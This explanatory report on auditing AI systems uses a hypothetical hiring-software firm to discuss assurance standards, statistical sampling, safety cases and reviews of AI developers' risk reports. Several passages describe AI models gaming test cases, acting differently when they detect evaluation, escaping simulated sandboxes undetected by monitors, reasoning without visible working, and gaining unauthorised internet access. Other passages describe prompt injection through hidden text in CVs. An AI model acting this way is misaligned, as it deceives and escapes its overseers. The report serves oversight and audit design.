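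A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions. If one of those tests compared changes to Osterby's ranking instructions with their approvals, the auditor may be able to rely on it and spend the time elsewhere. But "processing integrity" means that a system processes information completely and accurately, as the company intended, so software that ranks women lower because of its design could pass.

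The sections of a SOC 2 report on customer controls and suppliers deserve a careful read. The first lists the controls that customers must operate themselves, and Osterby's might include leaving the career-gap instruction in place. An employer that never reads the list won't know that the accountant assumed the employer was doing this. The report can also leave suppliers out of the examination, so a clean report on Osterby may contain no evidence about the company whose model produces the scores.

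The AICPA has proposed adding AI to the SOC 2 criteria. Umesh reports that the draft covers AI governance, model monitoring, training data, manipulation of a model's instructions and risks from automated decisions. The additions are "points of focus", which help an accountant apply a criterion but are not separate requirements. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the changes would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. The AICPA is also revising the criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). An employer that receives a SOC 2 report from Osterby before the changes apply should not assume that the accountant considered any of the new AI points.

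### SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which developed the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, started to combine SOC 2 with tests of AI products. The partners call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). An accountant examines a company's controls, and technical testers try to make its agent fail, with new tests every quarter.

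Some companies had already combined these tools. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that it had added an AIUC-1 certificate to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. Fieldguide describes thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. An agent that KPMG uses to interview its own staff went through more than 900 tests, including attempts to hijack the agent's instructions (KPMG, 2026). A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk. As with other red-teaming, even a perfect score on the 900 tests would not show how often the agent fails in everyday use.

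The combination, which includes insurance, is close to what Falco and colleagues proposed in 2021. Schellman, an audit firm that works with the standard, describes AIUC as offering certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. An insurer that pays when an agent fails has a good reason to test it strictly, but a company that sells certificates has a reason to be lenient, and AIUC also wrote the standard. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how much insurance AIUC sells to the companies it certifies. So far, the praise has come mostly from firms that sell these services or hold the certificate. Comparing how often certified and uncertified agents cause harm would provide better evidence.

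For Osterby, a SOC 2 report could show that managers approved changes to the instructions, and the technical tests could show whether hidden text in a CV can manipulate the model's output. The employers would still have to ask whether anyone measured the shortlist ratio. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks are out of scope. Desai runs Schellman, so she has an interest in careful assessments, but her warning also applies to her own firm's products.

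### A certified company that committed fraud

Management certificates and routine inspections are not designed to catch a company that sets out to deceive. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and needed a notified body to approve its quality system before it could sell them in the European Union. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the system, and it visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008.

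PIP's documents described an approved medical gel, but the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, around 300,000 women had received PIP implants. In 2013 a French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud. Mas had told police that he ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV.

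TÜV announced all eight visits in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time had not imposed a general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect business records or examine devices, although a notified body had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV could carry out the visits the scheme expected and still miss the fraud because PIP supplied nearly everything the inspectors saw.

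A surprise visit would have left staff little time to hide the industrial silicone. It might still have failed if the inspectors had only read the same false documents, so they also needed to search the storerooms and compare purchases with sales. Suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants that each hold 300 millilitres of gel. It needs 30,000 litres, so if the approved supplier has sold it only 8,000, the implants must contain something else. The most direct check was to have a laboratory analyse the gel in finished implants taken from a hospital's stock. PIP could not have prevented this by hiding drums or rewriting invoices. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years and to test samples.

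Osterby's auditor can do all of this without a laboratory. A surprise visit could be a video call in which an engineer has to open the live instructions within the hour. To compare purchases with sales, the auditor can ask the supplier how many requests it billed. If the supplier billed 131,000 and Osterby's log contains 120,000, Osterby has to explain the other 11,000. They may be harmless repeats or come from a version that Osterby left out of the audit. The invented applications that the auditor submits through employers' logins already test the finished product.

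## Testing the system

The auditor tests the ranking software by submitting invented applications through employers' logins, and someone has to decide what goes into them. The quickest choice is to reuse Osterby's existing tests, which would show whether Osterby reported its results correctly, but not whether it was testing for the right things. The auditor can also write tests that Osterby has never seen, attack the software, or examine how it treated real applicants.

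### What each kind of test adds

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, said that outside assessors can confirm a developer's own work, check whether its safety claims hold up under different methods, or supplement its staff with skills and time the company lacks. This account describes what the assessed companies find useful, and it lets them choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply the assessors look. Supplementing the staff gives outsiders no assurance. A biologist who helps a developer design a test for dangerous knowledge, for example, is doing the developer's work, so someone else should audit that test.

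*Rerunning the developer's tests* is a form of confirmation. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Suppose Osterby's report on the supermarket chain's version gives a shortlist ratio of 0.61, just above the 0.6 at which its policy requires withdrawal. The auditor should rerun that test before any other. A rerun can expose a mistake in the scoring program, or show that the result changes when somebody rewords the instructions slightly. But rerunning a badly designed test repeats its flaws, so the auditor should first read the design and check whether the test measures what Osterby thinks it does. Reading the design takes less work than rerunning the test, though it won't reveal mistakes in how Osterby carried the test out.

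*Private tests* let the auditor ask questions the company didn't think of or preferred not to ask. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only validating the company's. If Osterby's engineers test for career gaps with CVs that say "career break 2021–2023", the auditor could write CVs in which the gap shows only in the dates or in a referee's comments. The Forum accepts that such tests can uncover risks internal methods miss, but warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality. Osterby can't point out errors in a test it hasn't seen, so the second firm the employers hired should review the private tests before the auditor uses them.

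*Red-teaming* suits faults that people would exploit on purpose. If only one of 400 attempts to hide text in a CV gets a top score, the low success rate isn't reassuring, because applicants who learn the trick will all use the version that worked. Anthropic, discussing its own audits, says that how much a striking failure should worry anyone depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit. This failure matters because any applicant can hide white text on a white page. The Forum notes that the most dangerous attacks may appear only after release, when many more people are trying.

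*Sampling real use* means picking real applications at random and checking what the software did with them. It is the only one of these methods that directly measures how often something goes wrong in practice, and it can find faults that nobody thought to test for. But it exposes applicants' private data to the auditor, and finds a fault only after the fault has affected real people. The auditor can then turn those faults into tests. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving one of its long-running models, and found that improving the model on them led to safer behaviour in production. Osterby's auditor could turn each upheld complaint into a test that every later version must pass.

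In the employers' audit, most of the auditors' time should go to private tests and a sample of real use, since these show most directly how the software treats applicants. The auditors can limit reruns to results near a threshold, plus a few chosen at random so that Osterby can't predict which. Red-teaming can focus on hidden text and on who can edit the instructions.

### How many applicants a ratio needs

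Suppose the auditor samples applications at one employer and finds that 40% of the men and 28% of the women reached the shortlist. The impact ratio, which the 80% test and New York City's law on hiring algorithms both use, is:

0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70

The software fails the 80% test, but the sample might simply have been unlucky. With 100 men and 100 women, the gap amounts to 12 people. To see how easily chance could produce it, the auditor assumes that both groups have the same true rate. The best estimate of that rate is 34%, because 68 of the 200 applicants reached the shortlist. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then:

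√(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.067

The observed difference of 0.12 is about 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the standard error falls to 0.021 and the same difference is about 5.7 standard errors.

| | 100 applicants per group | 1,000 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| On the shortlist | 40 men, 28 women | 400 men, 280 women |
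| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a gap this large if the true rates are equal | About 7% | Less than one in ten million |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.47 to 1.04 | 0.62 to 0.79 |

The confidence interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. In the small sample, it runs from women reaching the shortlist at less than half the men's rate to slightly above it. The larger sample rules out equal rates and, narrowly, a true ratio of 0.8.

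An auditor who applies the 80% test to small samples will often get the wrong answer. If men and women both have a true rate of 34%, and the auditor samples 100 of each, one group's rate will fall below 80% of the other's about a quarter of the time. Software with a true ratio of 0.70 will pass about as often. The report should therefore give the number of applicants and the interval next to the ratio, and treat a pass on a small sample as weak evidence.

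These calculations assume that the auditor drew the applicants at random from the period under audit, recorded their sex correctly and counted each person once, and that one person's result didn't affect another's. If 100 women each applied for ten jobs, their 1,000 applications might give little more information than the smaller sample. Each extra comparison also raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who checks twenty unrelated groups, all of which the software treats fairly, has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that looks significant at the usual 5% level.

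Even the larger sample doesn't show what caused the gap. Perhaps more of the women applied for office jobs, where the employer had few vacancies, and more of the men for warehouse jobs, where it had many. The auditor can check this by comparing the rates within each job. The auditor can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, to test whether the software responds to sex itself, but needs the results for real applicants to measure the size of the gap.

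### What 300 trials without a failure rule out

Some faults are rare enough that the auditor may find none. Suppose the auditor draws 300 applications at random, compares each CV with the model's written summary of it, and finds no case in which the model misread the applicant's work history. The same calculation as for a clean sample of rejection records gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p:

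(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. For 300 applications, that limit is 1%. At 120,000 applications a year, the software could therefore misread up to about 1,200 people's work histories, though the true number may be zero. "We tested 300 applications and found no errors" sounds much more reassuring than "we can't rule out 1,200 errors a year", but both describe the same result.

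The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Each trial is independent. If the auditor ran 30 CVs ten times each and the model nearly always reads a given CV the same way, the sample is effectively 30, and the bound rises to about 9.5%, or 11,400 people.
- The trials resemble real use. A sample without scanned CVs gives no bound for applicants who send scans.
- The auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%.
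- The failure rate stays the same all year, which a new version of the model could change within a day.

The bound doesn't apply to red-teaming. After 300 failed attacks, the auditor knows that those 300 didn't work, but attackers don't draw attacks at random from the same pool, and they need only one that works.

Larger samples are more likely to reveal rare failures. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once if it happens three times in 100,000. An auditor can't read that many conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll had another AI model grade the responses. Any bound on the failure rate from such a test therefore also depends on how well the grader recognises failures.

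### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A test with thousands of trials can still measure the wrong thing. Osterby might advertise that its model agrees with experienced recruiters 95% of the time. If those recruiters marked down applicants over 50, the model could get that score by copying them. An employer wants to know whether the software picks people who can do the job, but the figure only measures agreement with past decisions.

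Tests of frontier models have the same weakness. The Forum's examples include a biology test that may measure general knowledge of microbes rather than the ability to help make a weapon, and a hacking exercise that may reward puzzle-solving more than the ability to break into a real system. The auditor needs an expert in the field to explain why a high score should indicate high risk and a low score low risk. A low score is easy to misread because the test may have been badly set up.

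The conditions of a test can also make it misleading. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini put benchmark questions to the chatbots through their own accounts. Responses to the same question could differ markedly from one user to another, and from those in a standard test, where the model has no history with the user. If Osterby's software adapts to each recruiter's earlier choices, an auditor using a new account will not see what the software has learned from a recruiter who always skips older applicants.

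Developers can also fit a system to a test they know. Suppose Osterby learns that the auditor will use 500 particular pairs of applications, and adjusts the model's instructions until it treats both members of nearly every pair alike. The score improves, but the model treats real applicants no better than before. An engineer who fixes whatever the test flags will produce much the same effect without intending to cheat.

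To detect this, the auditor can write 1,000 pairs of applications, give Osterby 500 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. If the next version treats both applications alike in 98% of the disclosed pairs but only 83% of the secret ones, the improvement was largely specific to the disclosed pairs. Because the pairs were split at random, Osterby can't attribute the gap to the secret pairs being harder. A secret pair is much less useful once Osterby has seen it, so the auditor has to keep writing new ones, and the employers should budget for this.

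A model can exploit a test without its developer's help. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task that measured the speed of one function. The model did an unusual amount of work outside that function and tailored some of its code to the test cases. An auditor who read only the score would have overrated the program, so part of the audit budget has to go to reading what the model did.

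### Models that behave differently in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can distort an audit even when none of the questions have leaked, because the model may behave differently in the test than it does with customers. OpenAI and Apollo Research wrote in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

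The model may also react to the person who is testing it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study from the non-profit laboratory Transluce. They changed only the user's apparent identity, using 280 real or invented people in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave two Claude models each user's email address and a short note about the user's work. The models then predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded other answers and handled borderline requests. The right answers did not depend on who was asking.

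With well-known AI figures, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and 1.5 points less confident that they could solve a problem. They also graded 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These effects were tiny but too consistent to be chance, and they were larger for some individuals, particularly safety researchers. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. The study found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment.

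Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell's identity in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, but their answers still changed.

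The study has limits that matter to an auditor. It mostly measured what models reported about themselves in response to fixed questions, not how they carried out important work. The researchers chose the famous AI figures by hand and leaned towards safety specialists. They also expanded only the tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot and dropped several that were more objective but had shown none. The results may therefore exaggerate how widespread the effect is. On average, the models refused famous AI figures' borderline requests about as often as anyone else's.

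In a repeat of the study on GLM-5.2, the second-largest shift came from an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, the AI safety group. The same identity ranked only 37th on Claude, so the result may not carry over to other models. It should still concern audit firms, because an employer's name in an email address can affect a test even if the auditor isn't famous. Osterby's auditor should check exactly what the software sends to the model and make sure it doesn't include an account name such as "Audit Test 1". Running some tests under several identities would show whether the identity changes the results.

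A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test is about than on whether it recognises that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real work for OpenAI's customers and users. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results substantially when the description was right and harmed them when it was wrong. A test can therefore make a system look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

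Newer models may not follow that pattern. peralice took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the previous version's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. The difference between the two versions is still a reason to repeat the check on each new model instead of relying on results from the last one.

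Osterby's auditor should use test CVs that differ in dozens of ways, as real CVs do. If the CVs were bland and only the career gap varied, the purpose of the test would be obvious. The auditor could also add a line to some requests stating that they test for bias. If the model penalises career gaps less when that line is present, its scores depend on whether a request looks like a test, and the auditor should report less confidence in its ordinary scores.

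#### What a quiet monitor is worth

Auditors of AI agents often rely on monitors, programs that check an agent's actions or written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

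*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best result. A monitor that reads a model's written working can therefore miss more of its reasoning than before.

The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes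 that required the most complicated actions.

In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. An auditor can't just discard those runs, because the remaining 4% would be too few and probably unusual. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that a test is unrealistic. But even if no run mentioned evaluation, that wouldn't show the test was realistic, because the Transluce study shows that a model's behaviour can change without its reasoning mentioning the cause.

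Monitoring still has value. In May, UK AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time, and in December it still considered monitors useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But an auditor who finds no alarms in a company's monitoring records should ask how often the monitor catches misbehaviour planted to test it. If it catches 60% of planted cases, a month without alarms is much weaker evidence of good behaviour than if it catches 99%. The figure needs updating whenever the company changes the model.

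### Whether sampling real use solves the problem

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and took part in its study, is not convinced that human checks on random samples of real use are enough, because they don't let auditors "anticipate new problems before they happen".

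OpenAI has tried a method that partly addresses both concerns. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes taking real conversations with an older model, removing its last reply and having an unreleased model write a new one. Because the unreleased model sees what real users wrote, it has few clues that it is being tested, and it showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as models do in real use. OpenAI can then count the new model's failures before releasing it.

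Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates. Across this and earlier releases, their method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half. Tests made from deliberately difficult prompts predicted seven correctly. For GPT-5.4, they found that the method had no overall advantage over assuming that rates would stay the same, although it did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed most.

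The study's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a superficial web search as if it were using a calculator. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the live service, which better engineering might fix. The study also left out business accounts and software that reaches the model through OpenAI's programming interface. A company like Osterby uses a model through such an interface, so the forecasts may not hold for its applicants.

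Outsiders usually can't obtain a developer's private conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll found that public ones can partly replace them. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The rates of misbehaviour predicted from these older conversations were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. For misbehaviour linked to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds. An auditor could use the method today for a chatbot's ordinary failures, but not for an agent that works alone for hours.

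Osterby's auditor is in a better position because the employers hold last year's applications. They could let the auditor run these through each new version with personal details removed, though some details, such as dates that reveal a career gap, would have to stay. This would show how the new version ranks last year's applicants, but not how it handles a trick that applicants learn next month or an employer in a trade that Osterby has never served.

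Chiodo is right that auditors need evidence from real use, and replaying conversations gives them some of it before release. Steinhardt's objection still holds for situations that haven't arisen yet and for failures too rare to appear in a sample. An auditor who replays 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a million conversations. A service that handles a billion conversations a year would produce that failure about 1,000 times.

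## Reaching, publishing and renewing the conclusion

By the end of the tests, the employers' auditor has mixed findings. At the largest employer in the sample, women reached the shortlist at 0.70 times the men's rate. The model misread none of 300 work histories. It ignored career gaps when instructed to, but one employer had deleted that instruction. Applicants' names reached the model in 11 of 500 requests. Three of Osterby's nine versions have no discrimination test on file, and the supplier billed for 11,000 requests that Osterby never logged.

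Averaging these results would be meaningless, because reading CVs accurately does not make up for ranking women unfairly. The auditor judges whether each finding is material, which in auditing means that it could change a reader's decision. Names appear in 2.2% of requests, or about 2,640 applications a year, although Osterby promises in its contracts that none will. Some employers will mind less if paired tests show that names don't affect the scores, but that is for them to decide. The auditor should decide what counts as material before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to set the threshold just high enough to exclude what was found.

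Findings can also share a cause. The missing tests and the unlogged requests, which look like two lapses in record-keeping, may both have happened because nobody at Osterby keeps a complete list of versions. If so, the auditor can't be sure they tested the right software, and all the other findings become less certain.

### Setting out the argument in a safety case

To write a safety case, a company states one main claim about its system's safety, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Britain made the operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

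Suppose Osterby's main claim is that its software does not penalise career gaps. It would need to establish four things:

- The instruction to ignore gaps goes to the model with every application.
- The model obeys the instruction.
- Employers cannot remove it.
- Osterby would notice within a week if any of this stopped being true.

The third claim is false, so the argument fails, however good the evidence for the other three. Even when no claim is known to be false, an argument that needs all its claims to be true is less certain than any one of them. If the auditor is 95% sure of each claim and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

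Laying out the claims makes such gaps easier to see, but people who already believe the conclusion can write a safety case to fit it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. The official review called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than thirty years. An auditor can guard against this by starting from real complaints and accidents and asking which claim in the safety case was supposed to rule each one out.

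### Deciding how much to check

Financial auditors plan their work with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious fault arises before anyone tries to catch it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks then miss the fault, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it as well. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a serious fault exists and remains undetected after the audit.

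Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that software like Osterby's would rank some group unfairly, and a 50% chance that Osterby's tests would miss it. The chance of a fault in the software on sale is then 20%. To keep audit risk to 5%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. Then the auditor learns that three of nine versions have no test on file, stops relying on Osterby's tests and raises control risk to 100%. The acceptable detection risk falls to 12.5%. To find a fault that shows up in one record in a hundred, the auditor would have to read 207 records instead of 138.

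An audit risk of 5% means that 5% of all audits miss a fault, not that 5% of clean reports are wrong. In 100 audits planned on the first set of figures, 20 systems would have the fault. The auditor would catch 15 and miss 5, leaving 85 clean reports, of which about 6% would be wrong. If 80 of the 100 systems had the fault and the auditor worked hard enough to catch 75 of them, audit risk would still be 5%, but only 25 reports would be clean, and a fifth of those would be wrong. A clean report on a careless company deserves more suspicion than one on a careful company, even when both auditors planned for the same audit risk.

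All these numbers are judgements. Nobody has counted how often hiring software ranks people unfairly before its maker tests it, so the 40% is an informed guess. The first two factors also tend to rise together, because a company that builds carelessly probably tests carelessly. Detection risk includes the chance that the auditor designed a bad test, which a larger sample can't reduce. Accountants often avoid false precision by rating the factors high, medium or low. Even with these rough ratings, the formula shows that the auditor has to do more where the company's own checks are weak.

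### Five checks with one blind spot

The case for combining existing tools is that one tool can catch what another misses. Suppose an auditor uses five checks, each of which misses a certain fault 30% of the time. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is:

0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or 0.24%

Five mediocre tools would make an excellent audit. But suppose that in 10% of cases something defeats all five at once. The chance that the fault gets through becomes:

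0.10 + 0.90 × 0.00243 ≈ 0.102, or about 10%

The fault is now 42 times as likely to escape, almost entirely because of the shared cause. Each check also misses the fault slightly more often than before, but holding each one's overall miss rate at 30% still gives a 10% chance of escape. Doubling the number of checks to ten would leave that chance at 10%. Adding a single check that the shared cause does not affect would cut it to about 3%, even if that check also missed the fault 30% of the time.

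Osterby's auditor has rerun Osterby's tests, written private ones, sampled the logs, interviewed staff and read a SOC 2 report. All five checks could depend on the same list of versions, which Osterby supplied. If they do, and the list omits the supermarket chain's special version, none of them will find a fault in that version. The supplier's bill is a cruder check than any of the five, but it doesn't depend on the list.

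An auditor can look for shared causes of failure by recording, for each check, who produced the evidence, how the auditor got it and what the check assumes. Anything recorded for every check may be a shared cause. Estimating how often a shared cause would make all the checks fail is harder, and the 10% in the example is not based on data. Even if this happened in only 1% of cases, the fault would be five times as likely to escape as it would be if the checks failed independently. So the argument for combining tools holds only if the tools fail for different reasons, and a long list of methods in an audit report is not evidence that they do.

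Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked some. Anthropic discovered these in August 2026 while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

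Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly reassuring, given how widely the company searched. But Claude never saw any transcripts that the first stage missed, and it was judging other Claude models. Anthropic's staff had found the fourth incident by another route, when an outsider's request for files led them to check the records.

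### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review METR published in October 2026 shows how an outsider can accept a company's conclusion without accepting its argument. It examined the section of Anthropic's August risk report on the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the intentions of the people who run them and so contribute to a catastrophe.

Anthropic had built the section much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. Another was that severe misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies) throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and another was that the company's safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if it had. Anthropic also claimed that its list of dangers was complete enough. The section described four ways the argument might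 be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. It also included a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to write METR's review before Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators, so they had less access than METR would soon get. They had only the company's internal report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate. Everything they knew about the eight claims came from that report, which made it a clear shared cause. METR had acknowledged after its first review of this kind, in 2025, that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

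METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

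METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic read the draft. The important omissions were in the public version of Anthropic's own report, which lacked some examples that METR had read in the internal version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

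How long a conclusion stays valid depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, the next model may well be safe too, provided the training works as well on it. But if a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that reason weakens as models become more capable. Someone who remembers only that METR agreed the risk was low could easily apply that conclusion to models released months later, when the main reason for it may no longer hold.

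METR (2026) had drawn the same distinction in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI taking over research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a major field of research.

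The March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, considered several of the supporting claims weak, and took some reassurance from the model's weeks in public use without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against frequent, visible harm but poor evidence against a rare disaster, as the Nimrod's thirty years of flying showed.

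METR's reviews seem to have been a meaningful check, even though METR kept rejecting the evidence and accepting the conclusion. It had independent grounds each time, and it published its objections where Anthropic's customers and rivals could read them. In the autumn, when it had far more access, it also disagreed with Anthropic on substance, because it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. But none of these reviews could show that Anthropic's own process would recognise a dangerous model, which people will need to know once the models are capable enough to be dangerous.

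### How an auditor words the opinion

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, Osterby complied in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and words the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that Osterby did not comply." The negative wording can sound just as comforting, but an auditor who looked at very little could honestly write it.

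When something is wrong, the form of the opinion depends on the kind of problem and how far it spreads.

| | Serious, but confined to one part | Serious and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditor found a failure** | Qualified opinion: "complied, except that…" | Adverse opinion: "did not comply" |
| **The auditor could not get enough evidence** | Qualified opinion: "complied, except that we could not check…" | Refusal to conclude, which accountants call a disclaimer |

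A refusal is a legitimate result, though clients dislike paying for one. Auditors who feel obliged to reach a verdict will turn missing evidence into a mild pass. Osterby's auditor has to report separately on three sets of criteria, so one report can contain three forms of opinion:

> Osterby's system did not meet the 80% test at Employer A, where women reached the shortlist at 0.70 of the men's rate (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79; 1,000 applicants of each sex). Employers B and C had too few applicants for a conclusion on this test. Osterby met the terms of its contracts and policies, except that applicants' names reached the model in 11 of 500 requests and three of nine versions have no discrimination test on file. The auditor reached no conclusion on compliance with employment law, because Osterby could not account for 11,000 requests that its supplier billed and the auditor could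 not establish whether the gap at Employer A reflects the jobs that men and women applied for.

An employer can act on this conclusion, but not on "broadly compliant, with opportunities for improvement", which the same auditor could write from the same file.

METR's October review fits none of the four boxes in the table, and METR did not present it as an audit opinion. An accountant who found a company's evidence inadequate would have to gather more or decline to give a conclusion. METR instead gave its best guess and explained how weak the evidence for it was. For a danger this serious, a candid guess from experts is more useful than silence, but a company that quoted it as "independently assured" would be misusing it.

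### Correcting the draft

Auditors make mistakes, so the company should see the draft before anyone else. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. In practice, correcting errors is hard to separate from influencing conclusions. If Osterby shows that it released eight versions and not nine, the auditor should change the number. But replacing "failed to test" with "did not retain documentation for" would change the finding, so Osterby needs to produce evidence that the tests took place if it asks for that edit.

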